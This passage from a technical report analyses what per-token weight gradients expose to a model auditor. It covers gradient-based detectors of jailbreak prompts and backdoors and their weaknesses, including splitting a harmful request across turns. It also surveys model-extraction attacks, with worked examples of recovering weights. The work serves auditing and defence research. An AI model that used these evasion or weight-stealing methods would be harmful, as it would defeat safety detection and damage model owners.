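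Murugan also points out that the removed part still contributes to the unembedding matrix's own gradient, because that gradient is computed from the full error. An auditor who receives it can see the part missing from the lower layers' errors. With the usual loss, though, the auditor can already get the same error from the output probabilities.

### Detecting unsafe prompts and backdoors

Several methods use gradients to detect prompts that ask for harmful content or try to bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). GradSafe (2024) pairs each prompt with a reply that complies and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. According to *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025), the gradients for unsafe prompts point in similar directions in certain "safety-critical" parameters. A detector can therefore compare a new prompt's gradient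 with a reference made from a few known examples.

The outer product shows what such a comparison measures. For two single-token gradients, δxᵀ and δ′x′ᵀ,

cos(δxᵀ, δ′x′ᵀ) = cos(δ, δ′) × cos(x, x′)

If the errors have a similarity of 0.9 and the inputs 0.8, the gradients have a similarity of 0.72. A high score therefore depends on the inputs as well as the errors. If the detector compares one row of the gradient at a time, the errors affect only the sign of the similarity, because each row is a multiple of the layer input. An auditor with access to the activations could make almost the same comparison. Real prompts have many tokens, so their gradients mix these products, but an auditor would still need to know how much of the detector's success comes from the inputs alone.

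The 2025 paper argues that GradSafe's cosine similarity has a "directional bias" and proposes GradCoo, which ignores signs and uses a broader set of parameters. The paper reports that GradCoo outperforms existing methods.

Unlikely targets, which give larger errors, seem to help here too. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how models choose German articles, trained a small network to compress weight gradients into one number. When the target was the correct article, the gradients were often close to zero and training became unstable. Incorrect articles gave more informative gradients. The compliant reply that GradSafe uses as its target may help for the same reason, since a model that would normally refuse gives that reply a low probability.

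Some gradient-based detection doesn't require access to gradients. Gradient Cuff defines a loss based on whether the model refuses, and flags a prompt if the gradient of that loss is unusually large. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) explains that when the loss isn't differentiable, the method can estimate the gradient's size by evaluating the loss repeatedly. An auditor with ordinary query access could do this, though it would take more queries.

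Gradient-based jailbreak detection may be harder in longer conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines it in multi-turn dialogues, and its subtitle refers to the method's "fragility". An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, so a detector that works on single prompts may not work on dialogues.

The case for finding backdoors with weight gradients is weaker. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that gradient patterns could reveal a backdoor even to an evaluator who has never seen the training code. But if a backdoor depends on ReLU units that are active only when the trigger is present, those units have zero activation and zero error on every other text. The auditor would see nothing unusual in either until they found the trigger, and searching for it mainly requires input gradients.

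To test whether errors improve detection, researchers would need to compare a detector trained on activations with one trained on activations and errors from the same prompts. Detectors that use activations alone are hard to beat. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) proposes one that looks for abnormal behaviour in hidden states, and Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors already did well on familiar types of lie with one hidden layer. Those lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar types, so errors have more room to help there.

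## Can the weights be computed from the exposed inputs and errors?

In a small network, an auditor can compute the weights exactly from a few layer inputs and error vectors. Each weight matrix relates the vectors on either side of it, which gives equations that the weights must satisfy, even though no single weight gradient contains the weights. A transformer gives the same kind of equations, but they are harder to set up and solve.

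### Input gradients and weight gradients

For the simplest model, f(x) = w·x, the input gradient is w, so a single query for it returns all the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) builds its method up from this case. The weight gradient of the same model is x, the input the auditor supplied, whatever the value of w. If the loss is ½(f − y)², the weight gradient is (f − y)x. The auditor can work out f from this, but the model's output would also give f.

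The input gradient is less useful in a two-layer network because it multiplies the weights of both layers together. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work showed input gradients give each hidden unit's combined weights in a two-layer ReLU network only up to sign, and that finding the sign also requires the model's outputs. Weight gradients become more useful because they expose the hidden vector and its error, which lie between the two layers.

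Two relations connect these vectors to the weights. The forward relation is

x_next = φ(Wx + b)

where φ is the activation function and x_next is the next layer's input. The backward relation is

δ_prev = φ′(z) ⊙ Wᵀδ

where δ_prev is the previous layer's error, z is that layer's output before the activation function, φ′ is the slope of φ, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. These are the ordinary steps of the forward and backward passes. The server knows W and calculates the vectors, while the auditor has the vectors and wants to find W.

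### A network with two hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and one output. The auditor knows this architecture and knows that all the biases are zero. The secret weights are

W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and v = (2, −1)

where W₁ produces the hidden units and v produces the output. The loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the target.

The auditor sends x = (2, 1) with a target of 4. The hidden vector is (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1), the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and the output error is 5 − 4 = 1. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the output weights. Both hidden units are active, so the hidden error is (2, −1).

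The server returns the output and two weight gradients. The output layer's gradient is (3, 1), and the auditor can see that the output error is 1, so the hidden vector is also (3, 1). The first layer's gradient has the rows (4, 2) and (−2, −1). These are 2 and −1 times the input (2, 1), so the hidden error is (2, −1). Because the output error is 1, the hidden error equals the output weights, and the auditor has recovered the whole output layer from one query.

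The first layer takes a second query. The input (1, 0) gives the hidden vector (1, 1), which the auditor reads from the output layer's gradient in the same way. All the hidden values so far are positive, so the ReLU hasn't changed them, and

W₁(2, 1) = (3, 1)
W₁(1, 0) = (1, 1)

The second equation gives (1, 1) as the first column of W₁. The first equation then gives (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1) as the second column, so the auditor now has all six weights.

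Outputs and input gradients alone could not have determined the weights. When both units are active, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ and its input gradient is (1, 3). Doubling the first row of W₁ and halving the first output weight gives a different network with the same outputs and input gradients for every input. But its hidden vector for the first query would be (6, 1), so the weight gradients distinguish the two networks.

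If the biases are also unknown, each hidden unit has one more unknown, so two queries are no longer enough. The weights [[2, 0], [0, 0]] with biases (−1, 1) give the same two hidden vectors as the true weights with no biases. A third input, (3, 1), rules out the alternative, because the true network gives (4, 2) and the alternative gives (5, 1).

An inactive unit gives much less information. For the input (0, 1), the second hidden unit has a value of −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it. The auditor learns only that the value before the ReLU was not positive. The unit's error is also zero, so the query gives no information about its output weight. The auditor would need other inputs that activate the unit.

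A network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs don't always determine its weights. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that for any finite set of inputs, there are two different ReLU networks that give the same outputs on all of them and differ only in a narrow region between them. With enough random inputs, Sarangi and colleagues can still guarantee a close match on average.

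### Counting the unknowns

The same reasoning works for larger matrices. If the auditor can use both relations fully, each token gives two products for a matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, Wx for a known input x and Wᵀδ for a known error δ. This ignores biases for now.

After m tokens, another matrix W + N fits everything the auditor has seen if Nx = 0 for all m inputs and Nᵀδ = 0 for all m errors. If the inputs are linearly independent and the errors are too, the number of unknowns left in N is

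(d_out − m)(d_in − m)

In the toy network, suppose the auditor also had the input gradient of the loss for the first query, W₁ᵀ(2, −1) = (1, 3). One pair then leaves (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1 unknown, and the matrices that fit are W₁ + c[[1, −2], [2, −4]] for any number c. A second independent pair forces c to be zero.

Together, the two relations give m(d_in + d_out) equations, but m² of these are redundant because the auditor can calculate each number δᵀWx from either relation.

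The forward relation alone leaves d_out(d_in − m) unknowns. The next table compares the two cases for the MLP from earlier examples. Its up matrix has 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, and its down matrix has 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Independent pairs | Up matrix, forward relation only | Up matrix, both relations | Down matrix, forward relation only | Down matrix, both relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
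| 2,048 | 33.6 million | 29.4 million | 58.7 million | 29.4 million |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 50.3 million | 0 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor needs d_in pairs with the forward relation alone, but only as many as the smaller dimension of the matrix with both relations. Adding the backward relation cuts this number to a quarter for the down matrix and makes no difference for the up matrix. Either way, a few thousand tokens can determine tens of millions of weights, because each token gives thousands of equations.

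Biases change the count only slightly. The forward relation needs d_in + 1 inputs, as in the toy network. The backward relation doesn't contain the layer's own bias, so d_out errors still determine W, and one forward pair then gives b. Inactive units have a larger effect. If each ReLU unit is active on a tenth of tokens, the auditor needs roughly ten times as many tokens.

The backward relation saves more if W has low rank. *Structured matrix recovery from matrix-vector products* (2022) studies how to find a matrix from products with the matrix and its transpose. For a matrix of rank k, k suitable products of each kind are enough. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026) shows that without the transpose, even a near-optimal rank-k approximation of an n × n matrix takes n products. *Querying a Matrix through Matrix-Vector Products* (Sun, 2019) also proves that some problems take fewer products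 when the matrix can be multiplied by vectors on either side.

Attention contains matrices of this kind. In a model of width 4,096 with heads of width 128, the product of a head's output and value matrices is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of at most 128. An auditor who could isolate both relations for that matrix would need 128 products on each side instead of 4,096 on one side.

### Comparing activations and gradients

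An auditor with full activation access doesn't need gradients to recover weights. If the server returns both the input x and the output Wx + b of every matrix, each token gives linear equations in W and b, and d_in + 1 suitable tokens determine them. The server returns these outputs as they were before any activation function, so the auditor doesn't have to invert one. Gradients would at most reduce the number of tokens needed for some matrices.

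Sarangi and colleagues prove a similar result when the auditor sees each layer's output only after the activation function. The result covers fully connected networks whose activation function is smooth and never gives the same output for two different inputs, such as tanh. For almost all weights and inputs, the activations determine every weight once the number of inputs exceeds the width of the widest layer. The proof inverts the activation function and solves the linear equations one layer at a time.

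The theorem for outputs alone requires far more inputs, twice the number of parameters plus one. For ten layers of width 4,096, that is about 336 million inputs, compared with 4,097 when the hidden activations are visible. The theorem also guarantees only that no other function in the family fits, and gives no practical way to find the weights.

Access to the residual stream alone reveals much less, because it leaves out the MLP's hidden units. The auditor then has only input–output examples of a two-layer network, as in the toy example without gradients. Token-level weight gradients expose the hidden units and their errors, which splits one nonlinear problem into two that are closer to linear.

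| What the auditor receives | What it shows about an MLP | Main difficulty in finding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of the model | The MLP's effect combined with that of all the other layers | Separating the layers |
| Residual-stream activations | The vectors before and after the MLP | The hidden units are missing |
| Token-level factors | The input and error of each matrix | Normalisation and the activation function separate the known vectors |
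| Input and output of every matrix | Both sides of each matrix | Finding enough independent inputs |

The usual ordering of access levels, which places activations below gradients, is therefore a poor guide to the risk of weight recovery. A developer who withheld gradients to protect the weights but returned every activation would still expose the more direct way to recover them.

Gradients have one advantage over any number of activations. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes a toy model whose MLP inputs use only 8 of 64 dimensions. The MLP's first matrix has 2,048 weights, but 1,792 of them affect only directions that the inputs never take. Changing those weights doesn't change the outputs, so Khilar concludes that nobody can recover them from the outputs. The hidden activations wouldn't help either, because they would also stay the same.

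The backward relation can reveal such weights. Suppose f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is zero for every possible input. The output doesn't depend on w₂, but the derivative of f with respect to x₂ is w₂. In a deeper network, the previous layer's error contains this derivative. But someone who only wanted a working copy of the model wouldn't need w₂.

### What changes in a transformer

The calculation for the toy network relied on seeing the vectors directly on both sides of each matrix. In a transformer, normalisation and the residual stream often come between one matrix and the next.

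An MLP adds its output to the residual stream:

r_after = r_before + W_down a

where a is the vector of hidden units. Gradients reveal a, but the auditor can't subtract r_before from r_after to get W_down a, because normalisation hides their lengths.

The missing lengths complicate the equations but don't remove most of their information, because each token adds only two unknown lengths and gives 4,096 equations. The unknown gains add a few thousand more values to solve for, but these are the same for every token. If the developer returned the lengths, the auditor would need only the gains to do the subtraction.

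Normalisation also affects the backward relation for the up matrix. Backpropagation through RMSNorm rescales the error and removes its component along the residual vector, so the auditor sees an altered version of Wᵀδ. The backward relation for the down matrix is unaffected because it lies within the MLP. In an MLP with an ungated ReLU, this relation is the same as in the toy network.

The smooth activation functions in recent models also make recovery harder. SiLU, a common one, gives about −0.19 for both −0.5 and −2.5, so an auditor who sees −0.19 can't tell which value went in. The theorem for tanh therefore doesn't cover SiLU. In a gated MLP, each hidden unit is the product of two numbers computed with different weight matrices, so a hidden value of 6 could come from 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. The equations for the two matrices are no longer separate or linear. They can still have a unique solution,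 but the simple count above no longer shows how much data would determine it.

### Weights that attention doesn't fix

Attention uses the query and key matrices only through their product. For a query vector q = W_Q x and a key vector k = W_K x′, the raw score is proportional to

qᵀk = xᵀ W_QᵀW_K x′

Replacing W_Q with RW_Q and W_K with R⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix R, leaves every attention score unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this freedom. With a head width of 128, R has 16,384 free entries. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that the attention output determines only their product.

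Models that rotate queries and keys by position allow fewer choices of R, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the weights can still be scaled without changing the outputs, for example by doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights. This halves the query gradient and doubles the key gradient. Gradients can therefore distinguish between weights that produce the same outputs, which makes exact recovery more feasible than from outputs alone.

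This freedom doesn't protect the model from being copied, since any pair of query and key matrices with the right product works equally well. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore merges the two matrices from the start. It also proves that the outputs of an attention layer with several heads don't generally determine even the merged matrices. If two heads always attend to the same positions, for example, only the sum of their contributions affects the output. Multi-head attention becomes identifiable if the heads' parameters lie in orthogonal subspaces, according to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026). An auditor with gradients may not need that condition, because the output matrix's input contains each head's result separately.

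Finding the merged query–key matrix also requires reversing the softmax. If a head gives one position a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, their raw scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1. Each such difference gives a linear equation in the entries of the merged matrix. Sarangi and colleagues use this to prove that hidden activations can identify the function of every layer in a stack of attention layers. They first find the value–output product from single-token inputs, where the attention weight is always 1.

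With 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 entries, their theorem requires 266,241 short inputs, far more than for a fully connected network of the same width but far fewer than the number of weights. They left out MLPs and normalisation to keep the mathematics tractable, so the theorem doesn't cover a complete transformer. It also assumes that the researcher can choose any input vectors, while an auditor can send only tokens.

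### Sums, similar inputs and rounding

Summing over tokens causes a different problem, because activation functions don't preserve sums. In the toy network, the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1) produce the hidden vectors (3, 1) and (1, 0). If both have an output error of 1, the output layer's summed gradient is (4, 1). But applying W₁ to the summed input, (2, 2), gives (4, 0). An auditor who treated the sums as one token would get the wrong weights.

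Summing alone is weak protection, though, because an auditor can use one-token texts or isolate one position in the last block. It matters more whether the resulting vectors differ enough from one another. In many models, a few entries dominate the first token's residual vector, so the inputs from one-token texts may all be nearly parallel.

Nearly parallel inputs make the equations ill-conditioned, which means small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. Suppose the second query in the toy example had been (2.02, 1) instead of (1, 0). The hidden vectors would be (3, 1) and (3.02, 1.02), which differ by 0.02 in each entry. Dividing this difference by 0.02 gives the first column of W₁, (1, 1). But an error of 0.01 in one entry of the second hidden vector would change the corresponding weight in that column by 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the original query.

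Researchers disagree about how much of the available space real activations fill. They often measure this by effective rank, an estimate of how many directions account for most of the variation. *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration* (2026) found that the effective rank of normalised hidden states was far below the vector width at every layer of three models. It was about 18 to 21 at the embedding layer of GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) used 10 million residual-stream vectors and 10 million attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank was about 90% of the width for the residual stream and 60% for attention outputs.

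The amount of text probably explains much of the difference. One text uses few of the tokens in the vocabulary and covers few subjects, while 10 million vectors come from many texts. An auditor trying to recover weights would therefore need varied texts and, in practice, probably far more than the minimum of 4,096 pairs.

Errors may be less varied than activations in early layers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B affect its final state. The linear map that describes this effect had an effective rank of about 436 across the last layer alone, but only 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 from the first layer to the last. Backpropagation applies the transpose of this map, so the errors that reach the first layer on a given text should lie mostly along a few directions. The map can change from text to text, so many texts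 together might cover more directions, but the backward relation is probably weakest in the early layers.

A low effective rank doesn't make the equations unsolvable, because the activations still vary slightly along the remaining directions. How much the auditor can recover then depends on rounding. If the activations vary a thousand times less along one direction than along another, bfloat16's rounding error of up to 0.4% in the larger component can be four times the size of the smaller one. The auditor could reduce the error by averaging over many tokens, but if the rounding errors are independent, halving it takes four times as many tokens.

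Most exact methods avoid this difficulty by assuming more precise arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues, for example, assume that the model runs in 64-bit arithmetic. But Bhattamishra and colleagues allow errors in the model's answers, and prove that a learner can still estimate the weights of a single attention head to a chosen accuracy if the errors are small enough and the weights satisfy certain bounds.

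An auditor with token-level factors has one advantage over someone who sees only outputs. Methods that use outputs often recover a network one layer at a time, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes, so a mistake in one layer can spoil the next. The auditor can see the vectors around each matrix and work on each matrix or small group of matrices separately, so mistakes don't build up in the same way.

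### Has anyone done this?

No published study appears to have recovered the weights of a transformer of any size from its weight gradients. Model extraction typically relies on black-box queries, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), so researchers have had little reason to study an interface that returns gradients.

The closest result uses activations. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) examines systems in which a user and a server run a model together without showing each other their data. The server shuffles the entries of some activations before letting the user see them. The attack matches the shuffled activations with one another and then solves linear equations for the weights. The recovered weights are in a shuffled order, but the copied model works the same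 way as the original. The tests used two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. This supports the claim that activations on both sides of a matrix are enough to recover its weights in a real transformer, but not the claim that weight gradients are enough.

The closest work that uses gradients is by Li and colleagues. In the training scheme they study, users run the first layers of an image classifier and a server runs the rest. The server sends back the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations it received, but not its predictions. When the server held five layers, an attacker without any of the original training data could train a substitute with about 85% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the original. When the server held many layers, the attacks failed badly.

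That result doesn't show that exposing weight gradients would be safe in deep models. The attackers in Li and colleagues' study saw one derivative at the boundary of the hidden part, while an auditor with weight gradients would see vectors inside every layer. The attackers also trained substitute models to imitate the model's behaviour, instead of solving for its weights.

Earlier work had proposed a way to recover the exact weights of a network with one hidden layer from input gradients, but *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that nobody had implemented it in practice. The lack of experiments on weight gradients is therefore weak evidence that recovery is difficult. Researchers could test recovery from weight gradients on an open-weight language model by computing each token's layer inputs and backpropagated errors at normal precision, trying to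 solve for the weights, and comparing the results with the real weights.

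## What have model-extraction studies achieved with less access?

Researchers have recovered entire small networks, and single layers of much larger ones, from interfaces that return far less information than weight gradients. None of the attacks described here recovered any layer of a commercial language model except the last.

Model extraction usually has one of two goals. In imitation, the attacker trains a new model to give the same answers as the original. In functionally equivalent extraction, the attacker looks for weights that produce the original's output on every input. An accurate imitation may have completely different weights, so its accuracy is no evidence that the attacker recovered any of the original weights.

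### Input gradients

Some services explain an image classifier's decision by showing how strongly each pixel affects it, which can amount to returning the input gradient. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that recovers a two-layer ReLU network from its outputs and input gradients.

While the same hidden units stay active, such a network is linear and its input gradient is constant. The gradient is the sum of the active units' input weights, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. When one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes only by that unit's term.

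The toy network from the previous section has hidden units x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with output weights 2 and −1. Its input gradient is (1, 3) at the input (3, 1) and (2, 2) at (0, 1), so a unit must switch on or off somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, (1.5, 1), and gets (1, 3) again, so the switch lies between (0, 1) and (1.5, 1). Repeating this step leads to (1, 1), where the gradients on either side differ by (1, −1). Up to sign, this difference is the second unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight.

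The algorithm searches along a random line until it has found every unit. It must then determine the signs, because −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and −ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are different functions but change the gradient in the same way where the unit switches on or off. For a network with h hidden units, Milli and colleagues find the signs by solving 2h linear equations, using the outputs at h points and at their negatives.

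The whole procedure takes on the order of h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. This is close to the minimum. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, and each query returns 785 numbers, so counting unknowns suggests at least 100 queries. The proof assumes that the hidden units' input weights are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left three-layer networks as an open question.

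An attacker who sees only outputs can estimate the same gradients by changing each input slightly. With d inputs, this raises the number of queries to the order of d × h log h. For this kind of network, input gradients therefore reduce the number of queries but give the attacker no information that the outputs couldn't provide.

Milli and colleagues also trained imitations of larger networks to match both outputs and input gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an imitation of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when using outputs alone. For the same type of network on CIFAR-10, the numbers were 100 and 10,000. The reduction was smaller for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, where reaching 75% accuracy took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without.

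The benefit of gradients also depended on what the attacker knew. Gradients barely helped when the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11. They helped more when the attacker had no real digits and sent random noise instead. With noise queries, the imitation of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 output queries.

MEGEX, a later attack that uses no training images, reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, according to *SoK*, a survey by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. An earlier method without gradients used 20 million. This eightfold reduction is moderate and close to what Milli and colleagues found for their deeper classifiers, though an attacker without real images needs far more queries.

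Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should compare an attacker who has gradient explanations with the same attacker without them. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether an attack succeeded because of the gradients or because of something else the attacker had.

### Split learning

This problem affects the split-learning results of Li and colleagues, who tested five attacks on a VGG-11 image classifier. The attackers knew the classifier's early layers and imitated the hidden later ones.

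One attack sends each image several times with different labels, because each label gives a different derivative. The attacker then trains a substitute for the hidden layers until its derivatives match the server's. This worked very well when the server hid only a few layers. Another attack uses the derivatives to construct, for each class, an input that the model confidently assigns to that class, then trains the substitute on these inputs.

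With five hidden layers, the best attacks produced a model with over 90% accuracy. But one of the most effective attacks did not use the derivatives. It kept the known early layers and trained new later ones on a sample of the original training data, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about what gradients reveal. Li and colleagues achieved roughly 85% without any of that data, which is more relevant, though the attacker still had the early layers.

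The model's outputs would have been more useful to an attacker than these derivatives when the server hid many layers. In a separate test, Li and colleagues allowed prediction queries and ran two existing imitation attacks with images from a similar dataset. Given enough queries, both produced very accurate copies even when most of the network was hidden.

An auditor would avoid one of the attackers' difficulties, because the weights of a model under audit normally stay fixed. When the attackers queried a model that was learning from scratch, its weights changed between queries, so the same input gave very different derivatives at different times.

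### Logits

The best-known extraction from a commercial language model needed no gradients. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the unembedding matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for less than $20.

The attack works because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. If the hidden state has 2,048 entries, all the model's logit vectors lie in a space of at most 2,048 dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than 2,048 logit vectors will find that the extra ones are linear combinations of the others. A singular value decomposition of the collected vectors then gives the model's width and a basis for the column space of the unembedding matrix.

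OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users bias the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues varied these biases over many queries to reconstruct complete logit vectors. From these vectors, they found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its full unembedding matrix would cost less than $2,000.

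The matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the matrix has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total.

The coordinates stay unknown because different hidden states and unembedding matrices can give the same logits. For example, if the last hidden state is (2, −1) and the unembedding matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the logits are 2, −1 and 1. Doubling the first entry of the hidden state and halving the first column of the matrix leaves the logits unchanged. So does any other invertible change of coordinates, with a matching change to the matrix.

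The last normalisation narrows this down by placing the hidden states on a sphere. The logits therefore lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape determines the output matrix up to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues proved this, but had an efficient algorithm only for the looser result. Khilar fitted the ellipsoid for a toy model of width 64 and recovered its output matrix up to a rotation, with errors around 10⁻¹⁵.

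Weight gradients would also remove the rotation. The gradient of one token's logit with respect to the unembedding matrix contains the last hidden state in the model's own coordinates. In the example, that state would be (2, −1) for the original model and (4, −1) for the altered one. With enough independent hidden states and their logits, an auditor could solve for the exact unembedding matrix.

An earlier attack solved the same equations for a smaller layer. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied text classifiers that combine a public language model, the encoder, with a private final layer. The attacker runs the encoder to get the private layer's inputs, reads the classifier's outputs and solves linear equations for that layer's weights.

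When the developer had left the encoder unchanged, an attacker could copy a BERT-base classifier with at most 1,536 queries, twice the encoder's width, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input. The classifier's private layer has only 1,538 parameters in the two-class version. When the developer had also fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker knew the layer's inputs only approximately. In the two-class task, the resulting copy's agreement with the original was about ten percentage points lower than that of a copy made by an imitation attack, though the imitation attack needed 67,349 queries instead of 1,821.

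Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also note that the final matrix is ambiguous when the service returns log-probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output. Weight gradients don't resolve the ambiguity if the loss depends only on probabilities, because the entries of the error vector then add up to zero and the shared vector cancels out of the backward pass too. A loss based on one raw logit would reveal the shared vector.

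### Outputs and labels

Attackers can recover ReLU networks from outputs alone by making small changes to the input and searching for the points where units switch on or off. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) used small input changes in place of the gradients that Milli and colleagues had used, for networks with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treated extraction as a code-breaking problem and extended the approach to any number of hidden layers.

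The slope of the network's output changes at a switching point. In the toy network, the second unit switches at (1, 1), where the output is 4. Raising the first input by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1, to 4.1, while lowering it by 0.1 decreases the output by 0.2, to 3.8. If no unit switched there, the two changes would be equal in size.

Doing the same with the second input also gives a shortfall of 0.1, so the unit's two weights have the same size. Moving both inputs together gives no shortfall, whereas weights with the same sign would have given 0.2, so the weights must be proportional to (1, −1). The attacker separately finds which weight is positive, recovers the layer's other units, and then treats the next layer as if it were the first.

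Most attacks of this kind assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* removes that assumption for fully connected ReLU networks by testing guesses about each layer's width. If the guess is too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in one zero for each extra unit, so guessing five units for a three-unit layer leaves two zeros at the end of each vector. An auditor with weight gradients could read each layer's width directly from the shape of its gradient.

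Cryptographers have since extended the approach to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other activation functions, in work cited by *Normal Alignment* (2026). *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks whose architecture is unknown.

Others assume that the attacker sees only the winning label, with no probabilities. Two recent examples are *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Researchers still debate how quickly the work these attacks require grows with the size of the network. One paper cited in *Normal Alignment* is about whether hard-label extraction is "really polynomial", meaning that the work required grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

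Some of the newest studies examine parts of a transformer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a gated MLP from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight language model. The first stage of the attack alone takes 9,437,184 queries. The attacker can query the MLP separately from the rest of the model and receives 64-bit outputs, which no ordinary language-model interface allows.

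Bhattamishra and colleagues study a single attention head whose output is one number. The attacker can send any vectors as tokens. For a one-token text, the output is the dot product of the token with a vector v, which combines the head's value and output weights. If v were (2, 1), sending (1, 0) and (0, 1) as separate texts would return 2 and 1, revealing both entries of v.

Two-token texts then reveal the merged query–key matrix M. Suppose the attacker sends the tokens (1, 1) and (1, 0). Sent alone, they would give outputs of 3 and 2, so a combined output of 2.9 means the first token has an attention weight of 0.9. The raw scores therefore differ by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. The last token supplies the query and the two tokens differ by (0, 1), so this score difference is the entry in the second row and first column of M.

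For vectors of width d, the method takes d² + d queries, or about 16.8 million if d is 4,096. If M has a low rank r, the number of queries is on the order of r × d, which is about 524,000 for the same width and a rank of 128.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also show how to recover the attention weights of a one-layer transformer with a ReLU MLP after the attention head. Changing the sign of every token vector leaves the attention scores unchanged and reverses the sign of the MLP's input. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, subtracting one output from the other removes the ReLU, and the attacker can then proceed as before. An attacker limited to a fixed vocabulary can't reverse the signs this way.

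### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't scale to commercial language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly. They use activation functions other than ReLU, and they contain attention, normalisation and residual connections. They are also far larger than the networks extracted so far, and their outputs have limited precision. Separate weight gradients for each token would remove the first obstacle and make size less of a problem, but the problems with activation functions, normalisation and rounding described in the previous section would remain.

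A short note by an independent researcher, Khilar (June 2026), proposes another explanation for why extraction stops at the last layer: different weights in the layer below can produce identical outputs. The note uses the toy model mentioned in the previous section, in which a matrix B turns 8 numbers, s, into a vector x with 64 entries. An MLP with 32 tanh units adds its output to x, and the model then applies normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

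The table lists Khilar's ambiguities and the effect of each on the gradients, assuming the auditor receives a separate gradient for each input. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's first and second matrices.

| Change that leaves all outputs the same | Do the weight gradients change? |
|---|---|
| Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix to match | Yes, because the layer inputs rotate too |
| Reordering the hidden units, or reversing the signs of one unit's incoming and outgoing weights | Yes, because the hidden vector in W₂'s gradient changes |
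| Changing W₁ only in directions that x never takes | Only B's gradient changes |
| Adding two hidden units that cancel each other out | Yes, because W₁'s gradient gains two rows |
| Changing the coordinates of s and adjusting B to match | Yes, because B's gradient contains s |
| Changing how often each input occurs | No, but this doesn't involve any weights |

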